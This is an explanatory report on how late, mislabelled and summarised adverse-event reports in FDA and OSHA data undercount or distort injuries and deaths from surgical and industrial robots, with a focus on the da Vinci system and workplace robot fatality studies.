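According to the press release, over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among the reports with usable dates, 600,497 were late, which is 16% of that group and 13.5% of all reports. Two-thirds of these late reports reached the FDA more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and few were only a day or two late.

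Manufacturers were late with 1,004 reports of deaths (about 7% of all death reports), 198,051 of injuries (about 13%) and 401,442 of malfunctions (about 14%), so they seem to report deaths faster. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for devices in the FDA's highest risk class were late, compared with 6.9% for devices in its lowest.

Three manufacturers sent more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%), according to Schneider (2025) in *Study: Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. A Becton Dickinson spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company had not been slow to pass on customers' complaints. He said that after an inspection in March 2020, it had reviewed two million service records dating back to 2018 and reported what it found.

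The reports are still late. If a company technician recorded a reportable failure in 2018, the company legally knew about it in 2018. But late reports are a poor way to rank companies, because a company may file thousands of them after searching its old records and will file none if it never looks.

The study also relied on dates that manufacturers supplied. A company that entered the date of its records review instead of the date of the service visit would seem to be on time. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to require the date on its electronic form, which would prevent blank dates but not wrong ones. Because MAUDE does not show which events had the five-day deadline for urgent cases, a report due in five days that took 25 would count as on time.

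Late reports often arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor had a steady flow of on-time reports, but all of its late reports arrived at once, in the month the manufacturer recalled the device. These late reports, about 42,000 of them, made up 7% of all late reports in the study. Before that month, an FDA reviewer tracking the device's reports would have seen no sign that any were missing.

None of these figures is specific to surgical robots. Intuitive is not among MedTech Dive's five companies with the most late reports, but that ranking uses the number of late reports rather than the share of reports that were late, and makers of pumps and glucose monitors file far more reports than a maker of robots. Becton Dickinson alone had about 151,000 late reports. In 2013, the FDA received about 5,100 reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving surgical robots.

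The study doesn't measure any delay before the manufacturer hears of the event, which can be long for robots. Suppose a da Vinci instrument burns a patient in 2010, the patient sues in 2013, and Intuitive reports the injury 20 days after receiving the claim. The study would count that report as on time, even though it comes three years late for other surgeons using the same instrument.

Many da Vinci injuries seem to have reached the FDA through lawsuits. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, described a single da Vinci report that covered about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating from 2004. The manufacturer filed the report within months of the 2013 criticism by Makary and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins, so the oldest injuries took roughly nine years to reach the agency.

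Delays like this distort trends differently depending on how researchers sort the reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted reports by the year the FDA received them but calculated rates by the year of the event. Sorting by year of receipt can make an injury from 2004 look like a problem in 2013, while sorting by year of event makes the newest years look too safe because some of their reports haven't arrived yet. Sorting by year of event also requires an event date, which many reports lack. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found no event date in 32% of 943 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general.

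### Injuries and deaths under other labels

The person who files a report chooses its event type, which is normally death, injury or malfunction. Older reports could also be labeled "Other". Searching by this label is the easiest way to find harm to patients in MAUDE, but the label doesn't always match the report's written description.

Alemzadeh and colleagues searched the descriptions in 10,624 surgical robot reports for burns, cuts, organ damage and other harm. They found 160 reports that described an injury to a patient but were labelled "Malfunction" or "Other". Another 1,391 were labelled "Injury", so a search for that label would miss about one in ten of the reports that describe an injury. Including the 160 would raise the average rate of reported injuries and deaths from 88 to 97 per 100,000 operations.

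Some of those 160 labels may have been correct. The law requires reports only of "serious" injuries, so if an instrument breaks and leaves a scratch that needs no treatment, the manufacturer can correctly call the event a malfunction. But the search could find only injuries that someone had written down, so it would miss a burn if the description mentioned only the hole in the instrument's insulation that caused it.

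A hospital risk manager who wants to know how often arcing da Vinci instruments burn patients could miss cases by searching only for reports labelled "Injury". In the data that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected, 1,111 reports concern arcing or damage to the covers on instrument tips. Reporters labelled 193 of these "Injury", 900 "Malfunction" and 18 "Other". If the last line of a "Malfunction" report mentions that the surgeon had to repair a burn on the bowel, the risk manager will find that case only by reading the descriptions.

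A search for reports labeled "Malfunction" would miss most system errors and video problems. In a system error, the robot's safety mechanisms detect a fault, and the surgical team must restart the robot or continue without it. Of 536 reports of system errors, 468 were labeled "Other" and 44 "Malfunction". Of 275 reports of video problems, such as a lost or blurred picture, 236 were labeled "Other" and 21 "Malfunction". These two kinds of failure contributed to 59% of the cases in which surgeons gave up on the robot and finished the operation another way.

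Deaths end up under other labels too. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) searched MAUDE reports on all devices from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggest a death, such as "patient died" and "patient expired". Of the 290,141 reports found, 151,145 had the death label and 138,996 did not. After reading a random sample of 1,000 reports without the label, along with selected others, the researchers estimated that 23% of those without the death label described a patient's death.

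That comes to about 31,552 reports, or 17% of all the reports of deaths that they identified. The 23% applies only to reports that contained one of the search terms, not to all injury and malfunction reports in MAUDE. The label matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report labeled as a death, but not every report of other kinds.

The estimate probably includes some correctly labeled reports, because the researchers counted reports in which the patient had died, whatever the role of the device. The FDA requires the death label if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown. If a patient's pump fails without doing harm and the patient dies of cancer a month later, "Malfunction" is the correct label.

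Babic and colleagues found errors in the other direction. Only two of their 943 reports on AI devices were labeled as deaths, both for the same blood glucose monitor, and neither description linked the death to the monitor. They also objected to the label "Injury" on a report about a heart test that had wrongly come back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure, and the manufacturer found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. The label seems defensible, though, because Part 803 covers mistakes in using a device as well as faults in it. Any count of misfiled reports therefore depends partly on the definition researchers apply.

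### How a thousand injuries became one report

For about two decades, the FDA allowed some manufacturers to keep certain events out of MAUDE. It called this *alternative summary reporting*. The programme began in 1997 and eventually included 108 exemptions, according to Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, which he issued in 2019 as director of the FDA's device centre. It worked as follows:

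1. A manufacturer asked the FDA for an exemption for a well-known problem with a particular device, such as a stapler that misfires.
2. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer stopped filing a separate report each time the problem occurred. Deaths still needed their own reports, except in what Brennan (2019), in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, describes as limited circumstances.
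3. The manufacturer listed the events in a spreadsheet and sent it to the FDA every quarter, half-year or year.
4. FDA staff checked the spreadsheet for new problems and sudden increases, and kept it in an internal database.
5. From 2017, the manufacturer also had to file a "companion" report in MAUDE, giving the total number of events in the spreadsheet.

Before 2017, a surgeon searching MAUDE would have found no record of these events. After that, the surgeon would have found one report giving their total number. Learning more would have required a freedom of information request, which the FDA could take up to two years to answer.

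In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 public reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue at the same time. The internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports that year, so MAUDE held less than 1% of the total. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon interviewed by KFF Health News, had searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. In his survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

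A separate *litigation summary* exemption let a manufacturer file a single report, labeled "Injury", instead of one for each patient who sued, and send the FDA a spreadsheet of all the patients. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, listed as many as 1,175 patients in one spreadsheet, and all of them appeared in MAUDE as a single injury.

The report on 1,400 alleged da Vinci injuries was a litigation summary, and later summaries covered batches of 99 and 130. The number of alleged injuries in the first summary alone was about the same as the number of reports labelled "Injury" that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in 14 years of data. If every allegation was true and none of the patients was already in MAUDE, the number of known injuries would roughly double.

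The real increase is probably smaller, because a lawsuit contains unproven allegations and Intuitive may already have reported some of these patients individually. But researchers who had only the public entry could not check either point. Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she hadn't known about the exemption.

The FDA also created an exemption for patient registries, which medical societies keep to track how patients fare with a device, and this one did include deaths. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the Sapien 3 artificial heart valve, used summaries to report more than 1,800 deaths between 2016 and the time of the investigation. A single filing under the registry exemption covered as many as 347 deaths.

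In June 2019, three months after the investigation appeared, the FDA ended alternative summary reporting and published the data it had received since 1999. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million reports in the release, while MedTech Dive put the total at more than six million. The FDA had told reporters that it revoked most of the exemptions in 2017, but its own figures, cited by RAPS, show that it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the programme in the first nine months of 2018. Shuren did not mention the lawsuit spreadsheets in his statement on the release, so the 1,400 alleged da Vinci injuries may not be in the published data.

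### Were the summaries justified?

The FDA had practical reasons for accepting summaries. Larry Kessler, a former official who helped set up the programme, told KFF Health News that about 15 people had to review thousands of reports a month, many almost identical. A spreadsheet let them see quickly whether a familiar problem had become more common. Shuren added that the exempted events were well understood, that product labels often already described them, and that summaries left staff more time for new risks.

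The workload was a reason to let reviewers work from spreadsheets. Manufacturers submitted about 481,000 events through the programme in 2017. A staff of 15, the number Kessler remembered from its early years, would have had to read about 32,000 individual reports each. But the workload was no reason to keep the spreadsheets from surgeons, and the FDA showed in 2019 that it could publish them.

The stapler case undermines the claim that the exempted risks were well understood. FDA staff may have known that staplers misfire, but surgeons who consulted MAUDE could not learn how often. Even Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. Soon after the investigation appeared, the FDA began a review of stapler safety. By October 2021, it had issued new guidance on using staplers and moved them into a category with stricter oversight. It would have had little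 reason to do either if the existing warnings had been adequate.

Manufacturers also defended summaries as a way to avoid duplicates. Abbott, which makes a clip for leaking heart valves, pointed out that registries remove patients' identities, so it could not tell whether it had already reported a death in the registry. This problem is real, and lawsuits create a similar one if a hospital has already reported the patient's injury. But putting possible duplicates in a spreadsheet does not identify which ones are duplicates. Even if 200 of the 1,400 alleged da Vinci injuries were duplicates, MAUDE would still show only one report for the remaining 1,200.

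Recent summary reports have also made new problems harder to spot, although their main advantage was supposed to be making this easier. Kenner described a 2026 study in *The BMJ* that found many summary reports incomplete or wrong. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38%, it had selected "insufficient information" as the device problem. A reviewer can't find a new kind of failure in a report that doesn't identify the failure. However, individual reports can also be vague, and without the same figures for them, it is hard to say how much of this comes from summarising.

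### Summary reporting in 2026

Manufacturers can still file many events together, but they now have to leave a public record.

| Programme | What manufacturers can summarise | What appears in MAUDE | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative summary reporting | Well-known injuries and malfunctions | Nothing until 2017, then a companion report with a total | Ended in June 2019 |
| Voluntary malfunction summary reporting | Malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries | A summary report | Seems to be running |
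| Registry exemptions | Certain events found in patient registries | A summary report | Running |
| Litigation summaries | Injuries alleged in lawsuits | A single injury report | Unclear |

Voluntary malfunction summary reporting is probably the largest programme by number of devices. The FDA's order of August 2018 lets manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries without having to apply. More than 5,600 types of device were eligible at the start. The FDA can still demand individual reports if it sees a threat to public health. The programme's latest known change, in *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024), was a "minor, technical modification" that left it in place.

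The ban on summarising injuries works only if manufacturers label them correctly. If a manufacturer classifies a burn as a malfunction, as may have happened with some of the 160 robot reports, the burn could end up in a quarterly total, where researchers could not find it by reading descriptions of individual events.

Manufacturers can also request their own exemptions. The FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices*, as it stood in March 2026, says the agency decides case by case and has granted several exemptions for events found in registries. The agency requires summary reports as a condition and publishes them in MAUDE. But Kenner wrote that the FDA had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA's page describes the kinds of exemption it grants but does not name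 the companies or devices that have them. The page also does not mention litigation summaries, so it is unclear whether Intuitive could still file a report like the one on 1,400 alleged injuries.

MAUDE now has separate fields that mark a report as a summary, give the number of events it covers, and identify the exemption. Adding up the event numbers gives a more accurate total than counting reports. Two individual injury reports and one summary of 130 injuries, for example, come to 132 injuries, not three. But the total is wrong if manufacturers enter the wrong numbers. In the 2026 study, 11% of summary reports wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events even from people who added up the event numbers.

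## When records do not show that a robot was involved

An employer can report a robot injury on time and in full, and the injury can still be missing from every count of robot injuries. Consider again the worker who loses a fingertip when a robot arm pins her hand against a fixture. Her employer tells OSHA within 24 hours. A researcher can find the case by searching for "robot" if the report says that the robot arm caught her finger. But the employer could also write, accurately, that she caught her finger in a machine while clearing a jam, and then no search for robots will find the case. OSHA has the report either way, so the reporting fraction does not change.

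This problem mainly affects workplace data. Researchers can search MAUDE for surgical robots by brand and manufacturer, but OSHA's severe injury reports have no field that identifies a machine as a robot. In 2019, according to Claims Journal, NIOSH said the lack of standard codes made it hard to tell how often robots injure workers.

### Robots in the injury codes

US injury statistics rely on the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System, a set of numbered codes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics maintains. A coder reads the description of an injury and chooses the codes that fit. One code gives the *source*, which a notice in the Federal Register (2017) defines as the object or substance that directly inflicted the injury. Another gives the *secondary source*, which is anything else that contributed. Codes have up to four digits, and each extra digit makes a code more specific.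 For example, code 825 covers all trucks, and 8254 covers only tractor-trailers.

The version that the Bureau used for injuries from 2011 to 2022 had no separate code for robots. If a da Vinci arm had crushed a nurse's hand, the coder would probably have chosen 3729, the code for medical, surgical and X-ray equipment not listed elsewhere. That code covers surgical robots and many other kinds of hospital machine.

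Deaths involving industrial robots are scattered more widely across the codes. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching written descriptions, then looked at their source codes. Thirteen were coded under machinery for metal, wood and special materials, 11 under miscellaneous machinery, 7 under vehicles, 3 under machinery for handling materials and people, and the other 7 elsewhere. A researcher who pulled every death with these codes would also get deaths from saws, presses and ordinary forklifts, and could not use the codes to separate them from the robot deaths.

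### What counts as a robot injury

A new code would need a definition of a robot, but Layne says no succinct and unambiguous one exists. He quotes NIOSH's description of robots as machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, from driving cars to surgery, which, read literally, includes dishwashers. OSHA's description of an industrial robot is narrower. It covers "programmable multifunctional mechanical devices" that move materials, parts or tools through variable motions, according to AIHA's *Updated Information on Robot System Safety Published in OSHA Manual* (2021). That wording might exclude an automatic arm that only lifts parts out of one moulding press, although workers would probably call it a robot.

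Even when everyone agrees that a machine is a robot, they may disagree about whether an injury is a robot injury.

| Accident | What directly inflicted the injury | Robot case? |
|---|---|---|
| A worker servicing a robot arm falls from a height | The floor | Yes, under Layne's rules |
| A robot arm knocks a worker into another machine, which kills him | The other machine | Yes, under Layne's rules |
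| A driverless forklift crushes a worker | The forklift | Yes, under Layne's rules |
| A worker whose job involves robots dies in an accident that involved none | Something else | No, under Layne's rules |

The fall is the most debatable case. The robot might have been switched off, and the worker might have fallen the same way from any other tall machine. An engineer designing robots to stop before they hit people would learn nothing from this case and could leave it out, but a plant manager deciding whether to install a maintenance platform would want it included. Both choices are reasonable, so anyone who publishes a count of robot injuries should state whether it includes falls.

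The case in which a robot arm knocks a worker into another machine is easier to judge, because the worker would not have been hurt if the arm had stayed still. OSHA's technical manual treats this as a robot accident too, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2018). But under the definition of "source", the injury should be coded to the second machine. The robot could appear only as the secondary source, and until 2022 it had no code of its own there either.

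Washington State investigated the death of a worker who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed the worker. A code for forklifts does not distinguish this case from one in which a driver failed to look behind him, although the two call for different precautions. A researcher can find it only if the description includes a term such as "laser guided" or "driverless".

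### Forty-one deaths or sixty-one

Layne, who worked at NIOSH, had access to restricted files from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which include a short description of each death. He searched the descriptions for 1992 to 2017 in three steps:

1. He looked for "robot", "cobot" (a collaborative robot), "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driven", "laser guided", "bionic", "exoskeleton", and the abbreviations AGV and LGV, which stand for autonomous and laser-guided vehicles. He also looked for "lifting arm" in combination with certain machines that robots often serve, such as injection moulding machines and stamp presses.
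2. He read each description that the search had found and kept only those that confirmed a robot's involvement.
3. He read the confirmed cases again to record the type of robot, whether it was moving under its own power, and whether anyone was doing maintenance.

He confirmed 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, according to the description, a robot moving under its own power had made contact with the worker. Thirty-two deaths were in manufacturing, and 29 were at employers with more than 100 workers. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the car industry is, had six deaths each.

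The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 descriptions, and the other search terms found the remaining five. The 36 are 88% of the deaths Layne found, but the share of all robot deaths could be lower, because a description had to contain at least one of the search terms to be included. The search would miss a death if the description said only that a press had crushed a worker who was clearing a jam, even if the press was part of a robot cell.

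Layne believes that 41 is probably an undercount for this reason. He suggests that searching for "manipulator", "effector" (the tool at the end of a robot arm) and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) might have found more cases. Searching for robot brands such as Fanuc or Kuka would not have helped, because the Census descriptions leave out brand names.

Most of the robot deaths missing from Layne's total are probably in the Census already. He cites Michigan research suggesting that death certificates alone identify a high proportion of work deaths in manufacturing and from machinery, and the Census also uses other sources. Better reporting by employers would therefore add few deaths to his total, but fuller descriptions of recorded deaths might add more.

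The descriptions improved over time, partly because the Bureau allowed much more space for them from 2011. They included the type of robot for 10 of the 19 deaths from 1992 to 2004, and for 20 of the 22 deaths from 2005 to 2017. If many early descriptions were too brief to include the type of robot, others may have been too brief to mention a robot at all. The true number of deaths could therefore have fallen between the two periods, even though the number Layne found rose slightly.

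When NIOSH announced its new robotics research centre in November 2017, it reported 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017) noted that this figure also came from the Census. Layne later covered those years and two more but found 41 deaths, so at least 20 of the original 61 are not among his cases.

Layne does not mention the earlier figure of 61, and NIOSH does not seem to have published an explanation for the difference. The earlier count may have included search results that nobody had read closely. Layne rejected descriptions that used the word "robot" only for the victim's usual duties, so a robot technician who died in an unrelated fall from a roof could be in the first count but not the second. The two counts may also have used different search terms or definitions of a robot. NIOSH now gives the lower number and lists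 Layne's paper as a reference, so 41 is the better figure to cite. But 41 could still be too low, because removing wrongly included deaths does not add the ones that the search missed.

### Seventy-seven severe injury reports

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that workers survived. It identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

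Employers send federal OSHA between 9,000 and 10,000 severe injury reports a year, so the 77 robot-related reports are about one in a thousand of those filed over the period studied. If one in a thousand of the remaining reports described a robot accident without making clear that a robot was involved, the true number would be about double.

Sanders and colleagues also used the employers' descriptions to work out what the workers had been doing and what had gone wrong. They concluded that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and they called for more structured and detailed descriptions. An employer can satisfy OSHA by writing that a robot struck a worker in the head. That description makes the case easy to find but omits whether the robot was following its program, whether a colleague had restarted it, and whether it had a sensor that should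 have stopped it.

### Ohio's 1,076 insurance claims

The largest collection of robot injury records comes from workers' compensation claims. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the files of Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Each claim has a description of one to three sentences.

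Their list of search terms was much longer than Layne's. It included all three terms he had suggested adding, as well as parts such as "servo motor" and "encoder", and "teach pendant", the handheld controller that workers use to program a robot. It also included misspellings such as "robto" and "robbot".

The search found 2,399 claims. Three people independently read each description and rated it on a five-point scale, from definitely robot-related to definitely not. Suresh and colleagues kept the claims that all three rated as definitely or probably robot-related, and discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. This left 1,076 claims, or 45% of the total.

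More than half of the search results were therefore false positives. Some appeared because the keyword list was broad, since many machines that are not robots contain servo motors and encoders. But the result makes it more plausible that NIOSH's figure of 61 deaths included cases that a closer reading would have removed. Nobody should therefore publish the number of keyword matches as a number of robot injuries.

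Most of the confirmed injuries were minor. About 85% of the claims (917) were "medical-only", meaning the worker needed treatment at most and missed no more than seven days of work. The other 159 were "lost-time" claims, including one for a death. Lost-time claims accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost, and six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of it.

The study defined robot injuries broadly, counting strains from lifting robot parts and from repetitive movements while loading or unloading parts during routine work with a robot. Overexertion and similar strains made up 222 of the claims, about a fifth of the total. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. A count of how often robots hit people should exclude many of these injuries. The 623 claims for contact with objects and equipment are a better starting point, although they could include a worker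 who walked into a stationary arm.

Three people read every description, but basic facts were often missing. In 590 claims, or 55%, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Another 336 claims involved an uncaged robot and 150 a caged one. The robot was uncaged in 69% of the claims where this was known, but the share across all claims could be anywhere from 31%, if all the unknown robots had cages, to 86%, if none did. Workers and employers may also be more likely to mention a cage in some kinds of accident than in others, so the known cases may not be typical.

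The missing information also affects one of the study's main findings, that 76% of the claims (815) involved collaborative work with a robot in a shared space. The data do not support the conclusion that collaborative robots caused three-quarters of the injuries. Only 336 claims definitely involved an uncaged robot, so at least 479 of the 815 either involved a caged one or did not mention a cage. The researchers classified claims as collaborative based on the kind of work, such as welding or assembly, and many of the claims date from the early 2000s, when robots built to work without a fence were rare.

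Washington State's investigators search the state's injury data for keywords and also use reports from its safety inspectors, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. This avoids some of these problems, because an inspector who has seen the machine can recognise a robot that the employer called a press.

### Why the Ohio and OSHA figures do not give a reporting fraction

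Ohio had about 54 robot claims a year, while all the states under federal OSHA, including Ohio, together had about 10 severe injury reports a year that involved robots. The gap looks like evidence that employers fail to report most robot injuries.

| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries | OSHA severe injury reports | Ohio workers' compensation claims |
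| Period | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Least serious case included | Death | Hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye | Any claim, even with no treatment |
| Coverage | Whole country | States under federal OSHA | About two-thirds of Ohio workers |
| Robot cases | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Cases per year | 1.6 | 9.6 | 54 |
| Share with mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |

Most of the gap comes from the different thresholds. Ohio's most common diagnoses were open wounds, bruises and sprains, which employers seldom have to report to OSHA.

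Using only the lost-time claims makes the comparison fairer, but the two sets of records still cover different injuries. Ohio had about eight lost-time claims a year, nearly as many as the severe injury reports from all the federal states combined. That is suggestive, because Ohio is only one of those states. But a lost-time claim requires eight or more days away from work, which a bad back strain can cause without a night in hospital. Employers must report an amputated fingertip to OSHA even if the worker returns the next day.

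The two sets of records also seem to contain different injuries. Finger amputations were among the main injuries from stationary robots in the OSHA reports. In the Ohio records, fewer than five injuries in 20 years were diagnosed as amputations. Robots may have cut off very few fingers at the workplaces that the state insures, or doctors may have recorded some amputations as open wounds. The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Since large manufacturers use many of the robots, the missing injuries could be quite different from the recorded ones.

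The periods overlap only from 2015 to 2020. Ohio claims fell by about half over the 20 years, so an average that includes the early 2000s is too high for the years that OSHA's reports cover. The difference in period may also help explain why mobile robots account for 30% of the OSHA accidents but only 6% of the Ohio claims, because fewer workplaces had mobile robots in 2001.

Calculating a real reporting fraction would require matching individual cases, as Reilly and colleagues did for amputations in Michigan. A researcher could take the Ohio robot claims from 2015 to 2020, keep those with an amputation, the loss of an eye or a prompt hospital admission, and look for each one in OSHA's reports by employer and date. No one seems to have published such a match. The sample would also be small. At the 20-year average, six years would yield about 48 lost-time claims, and the number was falling.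 Perhaps only a dozen or so would meet OSHA's threshold, so one missed match would change the fraction by about eight percentage points.

### New codes and newer data

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its injury codes, but it is unclear whether the new version has a code for robots. The revision took place in 2022 and applies to injuries from 2023 onward, according to the bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. The bureau's *Request for Comment*, which introduced a draft in 2020, gives drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of technologies with new codes but does not mention robots.

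Layne wrote in a February 2023 paper that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still considering separate codes for robots. This suggests that the 2022 version had none, unless his information was already out of date. The Bureau now uses a slightly later version, 3.02, for deaths from 2023 onward, and that update could have added robot codes.

A robot code would help only with recent cases unless someone recoded the old ones. It may also take longer to appear in data on nonfatal injuries. The National Safety Council's *Occupational Profile* notes that the latest nonfatal data, for 2023 and 2024, still use the previous categories.

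Since 2024, OSHA has also collected a much larger set of records. Workplaces with 100 or more employees in certain industries must submit details of each injury and illness in their logs, and anyone can download these from OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* page. The first year's data covered more than 890,000 cases at over 91,000 workplaces, according to the US Department of Labor. That is nearly 100 times the number of severe injury reports that federal OSHA receives in a year, mostly because the logs include far milder injuries.

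These records have no field for robots either, and none for a machine's make or model, according to OSHA's *ITA Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026). Their injury codes come from the old version of the system, and only the first two digits are available, so a death or injury from product assembly machinery, the category that contained nine of Layne's 41 cases, would appear only as "miscellaneous machinery". Software assigns the codes by reading the employer's text, so it cannot identify a robot that the employer did not mention.

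The employers' written answers are more promising. Employers answer separate questions about what the worker was doing beforehand, what happened, what the injury was, and what object or substance directly harmed the worker. The last question has the same weakness as the source code. If a robot arm knocks a worker into a press, the correct answer is "press". But the employer can mention the robot in the other answers, so a keyword search is more likely to find it than if there were only one short description. OSHA uses AI and some manual review to remove personal details before publication, and sometimes removes the whole answer, so a few mentions of robots may be lost.

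No study of robot injuries based on these records seems to have been published yet. A researcher could use the two-digit codes to exclude falls from ladders and other injuries unlikely to involve a robot, search the remaining reports with Ohio's list of terms, and have several people read the results. This would still miss reports in which the employer wrote only "machine". Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. The number would also help when people disagree about what counts as a robot, because a researcher could look up the machine and decide, whatever the employer had called it.

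## Why more reports do not mean more harm

Even if every injury report arrived on time, had the right label and named the robot, the number of reports would not show whether robots were becoming more dangerous. That number is the product of three others:

reports = amount of use × reportable events per use × reporting fraction

The table shows a hypothetical surgical robot that surgeons use more each year. Over time, it injures patients less often, while hospitals and the manufacturer report a larger share of the injuries.

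| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Reportable injuries per 100,000 operations | 200 | 100 |
| Injured patients | 200 | 300 |
| Reporting fraction | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reports | 40 | 180 |
| Reports per 100,000 operations | 40 | 60 |

Reports rose 4.5-fold, although each operation became twice as safe and the number of injured patients grew by only half. Dividing reports by operations corrects for the tripling of operations, but not for the tripling in the share of injuries that were reported. The reported injury rate therefore rises by half while the true rate halves.

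### The da Vinci surge of 2006 to 2013

According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, yearly reports about surgical robots rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose 10-fold. Reports per operation therefore rose about threefold, which growth in use does not explain. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013.

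Reports per operation rose, but injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007, so most of the extra reports were about malfunctions. Intuitive's 2012 change in how it reported broken instrument cables probably explains many of them, because the rate of broken-instrument reports jumped in the middle of that year.

Few of these failures hurt anyone. The category that includes most cable breaks contains 5,092 reports, nearly half of the 14-year total. Reporters labelled 55 of them as injuries and one as a death.

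Early in 2013, the FDA and the press raised concerns about the safety of robotic surgery. Publicity like this can prompt hospitals to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored, and patients to call a lawyer. The FDA received 938 injury reports and 58 death reports that year, together about 65% of the injury and death reports it received from 2000 to 2013.

Many of these injuries probably happened before 2013. At a rate of 83 per 100,000 operations, 996 injuries and deaths would require about 1.2 million operations, and American surgeons performed only about 1.7 million robotic operations in the seven years from 2007 to 2013. Because the rates are based on the year of the event, these late reports raised the rates for earlier years. A researcher doing the same calculation at the end of 2012 would have had about 540 reports of injury and death instead of 1,535, and would have found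 lower rates for the same operations.

The steady rate is some evidence that robotic surgery did not become more harmful. Publicity and lawsuits should have raised the share of injuries that were reported, so the true rate may have fallen while the reported rate stayed constant. But the evidence is weak for 2012 and 2013, because some reports of injuries in those years had not yet arrived. Alemzadeh and colleagues also said they could not separate the effects of reporting changes from those of surgeons' experience.

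### Reports after 2013

After the surge, reports fell, at least in urology. *Robotic Urologic Surgery*, by Nik-Ahd, Souders and colleagues, examined 19,783 reports about Intuitive's products from 2007 to 2017. Reports about urological operations peaked in 2013 and 2014 and then fell every year. The robots may have improved or surgeons may have become more skilled, but reports would also have fallen if the publicity faded and people reported a smaller share of incidents.

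*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million operations. The reported rates were 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations. The combined rate of 58.3 looks like a clear improvement on the earlier rate of 83.

The two rates probably have different denominators, though. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted operations in the United States, while 15.9 million appears to be a worldwide total. MAUDE is an American database that receives some reports from abroad, and it is unclear how many of the injuries happened in other countries. If all of them happened in the United States, but fewer than 70% of the operations did, the American rate rose.

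Hsieh and Huang also found that, per operation, reported injuries were about 30 times as common with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as with the X and Xi models, and reported deaths were about six times as common. Differences in reporting would have to be very large to fully explain these gaps, so the SP may well carry a higher risk. But the much larger gap for injuries suggests that the company or hospitals also report the SP's milder injuries more completely, as they might with a newer model. Surgeons may also use the SP for different operations, so even a real difference in harm may not come from the machine.

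Another surge has since begun. The FDA's *TPLC* page, which collects the agency's records on each type of device, gives these totals for the category that includes the da Vinci:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,997 |
| 2022 | 5,727 |
| 2023 | 10,898 |
| 2024 | 12,872 |
| 2025 | 49,305 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 33,444 |

Reports almost quadrupled in 2025, while Intuitive said da Vinci procedures grew by about 18%. Reports per operation therefore rose about threefold in one year, roughly the same increase as between 2006 and 2013.

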